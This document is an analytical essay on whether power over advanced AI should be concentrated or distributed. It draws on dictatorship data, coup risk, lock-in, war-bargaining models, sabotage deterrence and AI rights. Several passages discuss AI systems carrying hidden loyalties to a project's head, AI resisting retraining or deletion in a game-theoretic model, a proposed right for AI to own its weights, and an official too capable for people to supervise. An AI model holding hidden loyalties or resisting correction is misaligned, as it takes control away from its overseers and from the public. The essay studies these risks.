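- A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be safe, rich and well informed.
- Over decades or centuries, honest advice and criticism would improve that ruler's values.
- The person who gets the position will be ordinary enough for the other premises to apply.

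Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance that a truly horrible person takes control at 1 to 10 per cent. Both figures are personal judgements, not calculations from data, and he stresses that he is very uncertain about them.

Bad information did cause some of the worst harm under past dictators. In 1959 a Soviet party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production in the Ryazan region. To meet the target, officials slaughtered so many animals that they crippled production in later years. An honest adviser who understood farming could have prevented this.

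Leopold II of Belgium fits the theory less well. In *How risky would it be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people?* (2026), a writer using the name cousin_it debates Herd and points out that Leopold treated Belgians well while his regime brutalised the Congolese. His personal security was the same in both cases, but Belgians had a parliament and the Congolese had no means of restraining him. Herd attributes the cruelty to the rubber trade, and a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need forced labour. But cousin_it replies that a ruler who needs nothing from people may have no reason to keep them, and could impose a religion or ideology on those he kept.

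It is also unclear what evidence could count against Herd's theory. Stalin had defeated his organised rivals by 1930, but he still ordered the mass executions of 1937 and 1938. Herd could answer that Stalin still feared plots and war, which is probably true. But if every cruel ruler counts as too insecure to test the theory, history can't refute or support it. A commenter on Herd's essay makes the same objection.

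Honest advice is more plausible, up to a point. Herd argues that a system that unknowingly flattered its user would make too many mistakes to be a superintelligence, so a ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. But rulers often do ask for it, and cousin_it expects them to reject any AI that second-guesses them. Herd concedes that leaders attract sycophants and tend to persist with bad decisions. An obedient adviser can inform a ruler who wants the truth, but has no power to restrain a ruler who prefers flattery. The adviser's makers would also influence the ruler because, as another participant in the discussion notes, an AI could lead the same ruler towards utilitarianism, Confucianism or an ideology it had invented.

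The premise about selection is the weakest. Herd thinks malevolent people make up less than 1 per cent of humanity, but he accepts that they are overrepresented in positions of power. Suppose they are 1 per cent of the population and each is ten times as likely as anyone else to win a contest for supreme power. The chance that the winner is malevolent is then 0.10/(0.10 + 0.99), or about 9 per cent, which is near the top of Herd's range. If each is fifty times as likely to win, the chance is about 34 per cent. Herd answers that people also gain power by seeming trustworthy, and he thinks the sitting American president is the most likely person to hold supreme power. An election would then be part of the selection, though voters would be choosing someone for a four-year job with legal limits.

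### How long do dictatorships last?

Political scientists often sort dictatorships by who controls them. In a military regime a group of officers holds power, in a single-party regime a party organisation does, and in a personalist regime one person does and can ignore both the officers and the party. In Barbara Geddes's 1999 count, military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personalist ones about 15 and single-party ones about 23. These averages are somewhat high because she left out regimes that lasted less than three years. Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a later book by Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, similarly reports that dictatorships run through a dominant party last twice as long as others.

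One explanation is that the party makes the dictator's promises believable. His allies will support him only if they expect a share of power later, but he could easily break his word. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that a ruling party can hold him to his promises, and that regular multiparty elections can strengthen the party's bargaining position. So the autocracies that lasted longest have tended to be those whose rulers shared some power.

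The effect of one-man rule on a regime's survival depends on whether the military or a party leads the regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that military-led regimes don't last as long as civilian ones, but survive longer when one man gains control. Concentrating power in one man shortens the life of party-led regimes. This makes sense if military rulers fall mainly because other officers remove them, which often happens, and if party rulers benefit from an organisation that a dominant leader weakens.

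A country may remain a dictatorship after its dictator falls. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) begin with Anwar Sadat of Egypt, whose assassins hoped to end his regime in 1981. Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, replaced him and the regime continued. Iran's revolution of 1979 replaced one autocracy with another, while Tunisia's uprising of 2011 led to a democracy that lasted about ten years. Only a minority of the autocratic regimes that have broken down since the Second World War gave way to democracy. Because a country can stay centralised through several changes of regime, these averages understate how long centralised orders last.

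AI might remove several of the usual causes of a dictator's fall.

| Cause | Example | What AI might change | What could still go wrong for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues remove him | Argentina, 1981 | Machines replace the soldiers and officials he relies on | Someone else controls the machines' updates |
| He dies without an agreed successor | Guinea, 1984 | He lives much longer, or an AI goes on enforcing his wishes | His heirs dispute who may instruct the AI |
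| Mass protest | Tunisia, 2011 | Surveillance finds organisers early, and strikes no longer stop production | A foreign power helps the protesters |
| Defeat in war | Uganda, 1979 | He gains better weapons | His enemies gain them too |

Guinea shows how much a personalist regime can depend on its leader staying alive. Sékou Touré ruled from 1958 with no clear rules for the succession, and his defence ministers averaged less than three years in the post because he kept replacing them. He had a party, a legislature and elections, but none of them restrained him. The army took power just over a week after he died.

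If a ruler no longer needs allies, he has no reason to share power with a party, and personalist regimes might become the most durable kind. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that AI could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any before. We can't estimate how likely this is from the historical data, because every dictator in the data depended on other people. The data do suggest that a ruler who still needed some human help, perhaps to run the data centres, would be unwise to abolish the institutions that kept his helpers loyal.

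### Contests to seize the centre

A single centre removes the contest between separate powers but makes control of the centre more valuable. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. The paper considers systems well beyond the AI of 2025, which would surpass the best human experts in fields such as military research and political strategy.

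They describe three sources of danger. A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him, leaving nobody to refuse an illegal order. The head of an AI project might build systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve him, and use them to pass the same loyalty on to later systems. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and gain a large advantage over everyone meant to supervise them. Controlling part of an army can be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

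Putting all development into one project would make each of these problems worse. Outside auditors would know much less than the project about how to hide a loyalty, and the project's own AI couldn't be trusted to check itself. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best systems. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so a hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect everything they used. But Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a single project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and protect its models better from theft. They advise governments to avoid a single project unless they need it to reduce other risks.

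Their remedies divide control inside the project as well as outside it:

- Developers should train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and should have independent groups test whether it does.
- Different teams should handle different stages of training, with security strict enough to stop senior executives from tampering.
- Auditors, legislators from all major parties and some outside experts should know what the best systems can do and how the project uses them.
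- Armies should buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person should command enough of it to stage a coup.
- If there is a single project, the legislature should approve its top appointments, and courts and preferably allied governments should oversee it.

Most of these measures would slow the work, so leaders in a race would have a respectable excuse to drop them. Davidson and colleagues also admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. They hope that agreeing on the measures early will make them harder to remove, since most leaders don't know who would win and have reason to fear a coup by somebody else. This reasoning resembles Weingast's argument about clear constitutional limits, and it is most plausible before anyone has a decisive lead.

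### Lock-in and the loss of correction

Regimes that took power in a coup could usually be overthrown later. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains why that might change. He draws on earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who call a feature of society "locked in" at a given time if people could not predict its long-run form before then but could narrow it to far fewer possibilities afterwards.

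Suppose a dominant power wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then makes every military and police robot obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident destroys them all. Since the working copies may change as they learn, it regularly starts up the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle constitutional cases.

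Other technologies could have the same effect. A ruler who never aged, or who copied his mind into a computer, wouldn't need a successor. A regime that could choose the preferences of the next generation wouldn't need to monitor or punish them, because nobody would want to rebel. People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics. MacAskill doesn't think any of this is certain, but he expects events in this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-term future will be.

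The enforcement method compares later copies of the AGI with the original. If the original misunderstood the constitution or only pretended to accept it, this method would preserve the error, and permanence would make the problem worse. In a world with several independent systems, another developer's AI might notice the error and oppose it, but if a single centre's soldiers, police and judges all ran on the same model, there might be no independent force left to do so.

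Ordinary mistakes would also be harder to correct. Bostrom explains that when a state adopts a ruinous policy, its people may leave, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to better results elsewhere. None of this works if one bad government covers the world. He suggests that a good singleton could deliberately preserve different societies within it, though it would have to tolerate policies it disliked and learn from the results.

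Lock-in can happen without a single centre of control. MacAskill notes that two countries could align their military and police AI with a treaty, if each could verify the other's systems, and that strong defences could preserve a balance of power indefinitely. The same technology that might entrench a dictator could therefore entrench a division of powers. It would also entrench any mistakes in how those powers were divided, unless the treaty included a way to amend it.

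### One ruler or several owners

The term "singleton" covers very different political systems. A dictator whose AI obeys him alone and a world republic whose AI obeys only lawful decisions could both stop an arms race, but they differ in what happens when someone in charge is malicious or mistaken.

At the top of Herd's range, for example, a given holder of power has a 10 per cent chance of being horrible, so the risk with one ruler is 10 per cent. If nine people each have an AI that can do irreparable harm alone, the chance that at least one of them is horrible is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61 per cent. If the nine jointly own one system that obeys only a majority, at least five must be horrible, and the chance falls to about 0.09 per cent.

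That last figure is far too low for real politics, because the same ruthless contest might select all nine, and one of them could bribe or threaten the rest. But the comparison shows that Herd's case for concentration supports a single system more than a single ruler. Herd thinks that a small cooperative group would probably be safer, and that it would be much better if the public directed it.

Joint ownership fails if one owner controls the building, the updates or the guards. Davidson and colleagues' remedies are meant to prevent this. The owners also need a rule for settling disagreements. One-man rule has a real advantage in an emergency, because a dictator can act when a majority can't agree, but a dictator can also cause emergencies.

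Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, opposes rule by a single power, even a benevolent one. In *All Watched Over* (July 2026), he responds to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines AI systems giving people resources based on what the systems think deserves reward. Barak considers this close to a benevolent dictatorship. He argues that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that training good values into a model can't substitute for democracy. He takes the risks seriously, but notes that American officials used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorists, to justify restrictions on freedom that later looked excessive.

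Barak credits the survival of the United States over 250 years to checks and balances rather than to the quality of its presidents. The Civil War makes this example weaker than he suggests. He also offers no design for applying such checks to AI, and he accepts that larger and more expensive systems will keep getting more capable, which favours the few organisations that can afford them.

His best argument is about the transition to a decentralised future. He doubts that people can get there by centralised means, because violent revolutions often produce authoritarian regimes. This is a problem for Forethought's temporary arrangement, since those in charge might refuse to step down at the deadline. A project with several owners is more likely to end on time, provided that none of them can run the AI alone.

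## Can a balance of power survive rapid AI progress?

Members of past leagues and federations rarely gained power relative to one another quickly, but an AI developer might do so within a year, perhaps by inventing kinds of power that nobody had when the members agreed on their rules. This is the most serious objection to drawing lessons for AI from those older unions.

### Herd's case against distributing AI

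Seth Herd argues that spreading very powerful AI widely would be more dangerous than concentrating it, and he has also argued that a ruler with secure power would probably improve. He thinks open models probably make the world safer for now, but he worries about later systems that can design new weapons and build better AI. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, while the owner of such a system might be far more powerful in a month.

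Defenders would have to prepare for every kind of attack, including engineered viruses, tiny assassination drones and hacks of the computers that control existing missiles. Suppose there are 20 kinds of attack, somebody tries each one, and each defence has a 95 per cent chance of working. If the defences succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 work is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent.

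Herd also expects the first party to break the peace to have a large advantage. A member that cheats in a repeated game has to face the others again, but one that disarmed everyone else with a new weapon would not. The most ruthless party might therefore win simply because the others waited.

Preventing this would require close surveillance, because smaller sites will be enough to build something dangerous as factories and chips become more efficient. Whoever could watch all of those sites would hold the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to prevent. Letting one leading AI protect everyone has the same drawback, since it could probably overpower the people it protected.

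Some people defend wide access to AI the way others defend private gun ownership. Armed citizens can't defeat a modern army, but they can make repression harder, and their sacrifices may inspire others to resist. Herd doubts that this would work against a superintelligence, which could control what other people heard about the resistance.

Herd's argument is strongest against giving such systems to millions of people. A union of a few governments and developers would have far fewer holders to watch, and each would have more to lose. Herd finds it fairly plausible that the United States and China could advance side by side, with nuclear weapons deterring each from sabotaging the other. He expects other leaders to sabotage their rivals before the rivals catch up.

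### Why a declining member might attack

A member might also start a war without wanting to dominate anyone. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is costly, both sides would normally prefer some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute. But a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to respect that division later, because no court could enforce the promise. The other side may attack now to avoid having to accept worse terms later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

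Suppose a declining member, D, and a rising one, R, divide goods worth 1 in each round. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. D would win a war now with probability p, but from the next round its chance falls to p − s. War reduces D's payoff by c per round, and d is the discount factor, as before. Fighting now is worth (p − c)/(1 − d) to D.

If D waits, the best R can do is give it everything in this round, which is worth 1. After that, the model assumes that R makes all the offers, so R gives D only enough to prevent a war, which is p − s − c per round. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(p − s − c)/(1 − d), and D attacks if

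ds > (1 − d)(1 − p + c).

With d = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.05, so D attacks if s exceeds about 0.056. A fall in D's chance of winning from 60 to 54 per cent would be enough to make it attack.

An agreement could leave both sides better off than war. If war also lowers R's payoff by 0.1 per round, fighting now is worth 5 to D and 3 to R. An agreement that gave D 55 per cent of the goods in every round would be worth 5.5 to D and 4.5 to R. R would promise this, but D knows that R would gain by demanding more once it was stronger.

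Patience makes this problem worse. If d rises to 0.99, a loss of about 0.005 is enough to make D attack, because D gives more weight to the later rounds in which it would be weaker. When the members' relative strength is steady, patience instead helps them keep a bargain.

The result also depends heavily on who makes the later offers. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), the declining side makes them, so it keeps the savings from avoiding war. With the same numbers and equal costs for both sides, D then attacks only if its chance of winning will fall by more than about 0.26. A union could therefore reduce the danger by guaranteeing its weaker members a strong say in future divisions, as long as R couldn't cancel the guarantee after growing stronger.

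Fearon analyses surprise attack separately. Suppose A would win 70 per cent of the wars it started but only 40 per cent of those B started. That 0.3 gap exceeds the combined cost of war, 0.2, so no division would keep both from attacking. Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, since a side that doesn't strike gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war on its own. Europe's powers, for example, had been at peace with much the same weapons before 1914. Governments that faced a new AI weapon every few months wouldn't have that experience to reassure them.

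German leaders in 1914 were more concerned about decline. They feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before either side develops it.

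A rising member can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. The leader in AI might similarly share chips, research or control of its best model. Sharing control may be safer than handing out copies, which would spread the system to more parties, as Herd fears.

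The formula also assumes that D could gain something by fighting. If c is greater than p, D is better off with nothing than with a war, so it won't attack however fast it declines. Nuclear weapons can make war destructive enough to raise c above p. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to change this, because an attacker couldn't fully test a plan to destroy every enemy missile, and the defender could use decoys, disconnected computers and unpredictable movements. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

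Like Miller, Peterson and Duettmann, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that a mistaken belief about a rival's AI could be enough to cause an attack. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten the period in which nobody knows what the other side has. Miles Brundage replies that competitive pressure already makes developers cut corners on safety. Openness would help reduce the uncertainty that concerns Kreps, but members could be more open without going faster.

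### How close are the leading developers?

The strongest AI can improve quickly without any developer getting far ahead. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have sometimes followed within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and it roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China was about six months behind the United States.

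Rivals stay close because knowledge spreads. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and a company can train its model on a competitor's model's answers. Just learning that a method works saves others from trying methods that don't. Wildeford and Delaney add that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

The gap in capability can grow even if the gap in time stays the same. If some measure of capability doubles every six months, a rival six months behind has half as much as the leader. If it doubles every month, the same rival has only one sixty-fourth as much. To keep its members roughly equal, a union would have to make leaders share their methods sooner as progress accelerated, although sharing would also speed up everyone's progress.

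How much progress accelerates depends largely on whether AI research becomes self-sustaining. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has discussed doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. These statements show what the companies are planning for, not measured rates of progress.

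AI systems already help with AI research by writing code and running experiments. For this feedback loop to sustain itself, each generation of AI would have to speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next advance. A shortage of chips for experiments could prevent that. But many past innovations needed very little hardware, so chips may not limit research as much as they limit large training runs.

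Forecasts of the speed differ too. Hendrycks and Khoja report that one critic, David Abecassis, thinks automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but they say most projections range from months to years. A rival six months behind might still catch up or respond if it took years, but might not realise what was happening until too late if it took weeks.

Comparing models also leaves out how many copies each side can run. In early 2025, about 75 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's catalogue of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China, though the catalogue covered only a fraction of the world's total. At that ratio, if both countries had the same model, the United States could run five times as many copies. This advantage will matter more as AI does more of the work in research, industry and war, and China couldn't remove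 it by stealing a model.

### Defence-first development

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and more secure software. He notes that mountains helped Switzerland stay decentralised beside stronger neighbours, and hopes defensive technology could give other societies similar protection.

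This is a partial answer to Herd, because some defences work against unforeseen threats. An air filter can remove many kinds of airborne germ, including new ones, so defenders don't always need a separate answer to every attack. But attackers need only one weapon that works, while defenders may have to refit millions of buildings. Many tools also help both sides. A program that finds flaws in software can help engineers fix them and criminals exploit them. Developers can give the program to defenders first, but that leaves developers to decide who counts as a defender.

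Powell also warns that a state may choose war if defending itself forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Defence would therefore have to be affordable as well as effective. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin accepted that defence might not be enough. As a last resort, he suggested hardware that would let international bodies cut the world's AI computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two. That might give defenders time to catch up, but it would also give enormous power to whoever controlled the hardware.

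Some defence analysts want states to prepare in a similar way. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without relying on winning or slowing the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint. In Fearon's model, resilience makes s smaller because a member that falls behind in AI loses less of its ability to defend itself, so it has less reason to attack early. But some countermeasures could have the opposite effect on a rival. A system that shot down nearly all missiles would protect its owner but make the other side's nuclear weapons much less useful.

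### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a less destructive alternative to preventive war, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would watch one another's AI projects and threaten to sabotage any project that was about to give its owner overwhelming power. They might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, launch missile strikes on data centres. If the threat worked, the leader would hold back and its rivals wouldn't need to attack.

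Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully autonomous AI research as a line that states shouldn't cross. They think sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to hide, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also suggest that states discuss their limits in advance and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic.

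Wildeford and Delaney object that nuclear deterrence works under much clearer conditions. A missile launch is easy to see and trace, and the victim can almost certainly retaliate. AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act. A sabotaged developer could rebuild or move its work elsewhere. Sabotage might also start the war it was meant to prevent, since American policy allows for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack.

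Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their scheme depends on prevention, more like efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than retaliation for a nuclear strike, so the threat could work even if nobody could identify the saboteur. They also think limits can be somewhat vague, because no state has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response.

This is a better reply to the comparison with nuclear weapons than to the danger of escalation. If preventive sabotage became normal, a false report about a rival's progress could lead to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say any race for superintelligence carries this risk. They may be right, but their scheme is useful only if its agreed limits and warnings make attacks rarer than they would otherwise be, and nobody has tried it.

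Hendrycks and Khoja report a different problem, raised by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Suppose success is worth 100 and saboteurs have an 80 per cent chance of preventing it. Continuing is then worth 20 before costs, while stopping is worth nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage would be expensive and would slow it down. If the expense and delay outweighed the expected 20, the state would stop. Other states could also persuade it to stop, less dangerously, by offering it a share worth more than 20 in a joint project.

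Even if the scheme worked, it might not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that projects would have to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not so secure that foreign governments couldn't get in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that deterrence will be temporary because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what states can do. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves see the scheme as a way to gain some years to agree on verification.

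Threats of sabotage also wouldn't protect countries that can't sabotage others. Without common rules on when an attack is lawful, the result would be only a balance of power among the strongest states.

### Monitoring without a single watcher

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Kreps and colleagues collection, think ordinary arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian systems are often the same. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or watermarks. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if governments bought only from members. The cartel would leave inspectors with less to examine, but it would do little about Herd's main worry, that the owner of a civilian system could secretly use it to design a weapon.

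Herd allows that several parties might be able to jointly run the necessary surveillance. Encryption could divide control among them, and an AI that anyone could check would answer only security questions. Opening a site's full records could require the consent of five of the nine members.

False alarms would limit how much privacy this preserved. Suppose there are a million small sites, ten of which hide weapons projects. A monitor that detects 99 per cent of the projects and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent sites would produce about ten real alarms and a thousand false ones. Inspectors would have to investigate about a hundred innocent sites for every guilty one, and the monitor would still have an almost 10 per cent chance of missing at least one project.

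Whoever chose the monitor's questions would also have a lot of power. A majority could start by looking for pathogens and later add questions about political opponents, so adding a question should require broader consent than opening a record. The monitor might also have a flaw or a hidden loyalty, so members could run several monitors from different developers, but they would have to decide what to do when the monitors disagreed.

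Joint control is also slow. If an attack could succeed within hours, five governments might not agree in time to stop it. They could decide in advance that a few narrow alarms, such as one triggered by an order for the DNA of a listed pathogen, would halt an activity for several days while they investigated. A false alarm would delay an innocent laboratory's work, but it wouldn't give any one government permanent access to everyone's records.

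## Could AI systems be members of a federation?

An AI monitor that several governments controlled jointly would have an important job in a union but wouldn't be a member. AI systems could take part in a federal order in three roles.

An AI tool works for one member. For example, a government might use a model to draft its proposals, and would be responsible for the results. An AI official works for the union, perhaps as an inspector or a judge, and the members together decide what it may do and can replace it. An AI member would hold some power that neither its developer nor the union could revoke, such as a seat in the assembly. Almost all AI systems today are tools. Even *The Digital Gorilla*, which counts AI as a fourth actor in society, gives it no lawful powers to use against the other three.

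### Would rights give AI systems a reason to cooperate?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that people would be safer if capable AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. This argument for giving AI systems legal standing doesn't depend on whether they are conscious.

A developer may retrain or delete its AI system at will, so a capable system whose goals differ from the developer's has a reason to resist. People who expect resistance have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which attacking means trying to permanently disable the other side. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals.

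| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays more. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

A right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Suppose this right raises the AI's payoff from obeying people who exploit it to 1,500, while people get 3,500. The AI obeys because fighting would bring it only 1,000, and people accept this arrangement because leaving the AI alone would bring them only 3,000. But if exploitation yields a combined 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that total satisfies both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves people with less than 3,000. The AI might also doubt that people would keep a promise that burdens them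 every day.

Trade benefits both sides. A company might offer an AI computing time in return for a new vaccine. A court could enforce a bargain of that size, but it couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because the winner would control the courts. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

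That calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would only raise the number of deals required. This is true only if both sides are patient enough. With a discount factor of d per deal, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At 0.999, all future trade is worth 3,000, so no number of deals would be enough. The numbers are illustrative, and with one deal a day, 0.9994 per deal is only about 0.80 per year. But the result depends on the size and frequency of trade relative to what an attacker could seize.

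Even with trade, both sides may still attack, because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to trade too. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10 per cent chance is enough. Rights could therefore make peace possible, and larger gains from trade would reduce the trust it requires, but neither guarantees peace.

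People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 20 repairs in an hour, and a person can produce one design or two repairs. The AI could make five designs in the time it takes to do one repair, so it gains by trading two designs for a repair. The person gains too, because one repair earns them two designs that would have taken them as long to make as four repairs.

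This works because the AI's time is scarce. If it can easily start another copy, its main limits are hardware and energy, and it might do better to take the energy and land that support people and use them to run more copies. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing left to offer. They apply it to AI of moderate power, which couldn't be sure of defeating humanity. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar limit in a simpler model, where conflict is the only equilibrium once an AI has no reason to prefer cooperation.

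Some critics worry that AI rights would make it illegal to shut an AI down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that courts already balance one person's rights against another's safety, and could do the same with an AI's rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that, unlike a person, an AI can go offline for a time without permanent harm. An operator could therefore suspend a system and let a court decide later whether to restart it, as long as the system didn't prevent the suspension.

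None of these rights would make an AI a member of a federation. A company can own property and sue, but it has no vote in parliament, and a legislature can change company law. *Against Coercion* (2026) comes closer to membership by proposing that AI systems have an inalienable right to own their weights and the computing power they need to exist. If nobody could revoke that right, AI systems would hold a power of their own. But developers would lose much of their ability to correct a system that turned out to be dangerous.

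### How many votes should a copied system have?

If AI systems also had a share in making the rules, they would strain James Madison's design for a different reason. His checks rely on ambitious people being weak on their own. A politician who wants to seize power needs allies, who have ambitions of their own, and recruiting them takes time and attracts attention. An AI system could gain allies by copying itself. Salib and Goldstein note that even millions of copies of a system would be best described as one decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate.

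Copies of an AI system might not stay loyal. Different tasks and experiences could lead them to different conclusions, and each would know how the others think, which would help any copy that turned against them. A system might therefore hesitate to create copies that could become rivals. It could reduce this risk by keeping its copies synchronised, but then they would also share every flaw.

One vote per agent is unworkable because agents can be copied. Suppose three developers run 100 agents each. If the first starts 101 more, it has 201 of 401 votes and can pass anything alone. If each extra agent costs a dollar an hour and the vote takes an hour, a majority costs $101. The other developers can respond by starting more agents, and each developer's share of the votes will then depend on its computing power.

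Even an honest count of agents can be misleading. According to figures cited in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), more than 770,000 agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but only about 90,700 were active in the first three weeks that researchers analysed.

| Who gets a vote? | How could someone get extra votes? | Whom would the votes represent? |
|---|---|---|
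| Each running agent | Start more copies | Whoever has the most computing power |
| Each model | Train many slightly different versions | Mostly developers |
| Each developer | Set up more companies | Developers |
| Each person, through one agent | Use false or borrowed identities | People, if their agents obey them |

One vote per model seems fairer than one per agent, but a developer can produce dozens of variants of a model with a little extra training. Someone would have to decide how different two models must be to count separately. One vote per developer avoids that problem, but it gives AI systems no say independent of their owners.

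Counting the people whom agents represent is the hardest rule to exploit by copying software. It requires reliable identity checks, and a popular supplier could still gain too much influence. If 60 of 100 people vote through agents built on the same model, and its developer can bias them all in the same direction, that developer has all the Banzhaf voting power. People could reduce this risk by approving important votes themselves, but the agents would then be tools of the human members rather than members themselves.

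A federation that wanted AI members could give each family of related models a fixed number of seats, so that running more copies would not bring more votes. Members would still need to agree on what counts as a family and who chooses its representatives. A developer that controlled a family's training could also influence both its existing representatives and their successors.

### Can people supervise a more capable official?

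Making an AI an official avoids the problem of counting votes, but people have to be able to supervise it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a superintelligent AI with a limited public role, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human governments keep all other powers, can override or dismiss the AI, and must periodically renew its authority. This resembles a federation with an AI at the centre. Rost assumes the AI at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds don't depend on the AI being hostile.

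He tests the arrangement against six requirements.

| Requirement | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and assess the reasons for decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can someone demand explanations and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct the AI or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
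| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels can't? | Fails, but better design might repair it |
| Resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Fails, but better design might repair it |

Subsidiarity fails because a successful AI would keep acquiring tasks. Legislatures might vote to give it more work, or it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and get approval afterwards. The boundaries between subjects are also often unclear. Rost thinks independent reviewers could enforce the limits of its mandate. Resilience fails because everyone would depend on one system. He would address this by having several AI systems check one another.

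The other two failures are harder to repair. The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people aren't free if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The usual reform is to give people more control over whoever has that power, but the ability to override an AI is of little use if the AI can outwit anyone who tries to use it.

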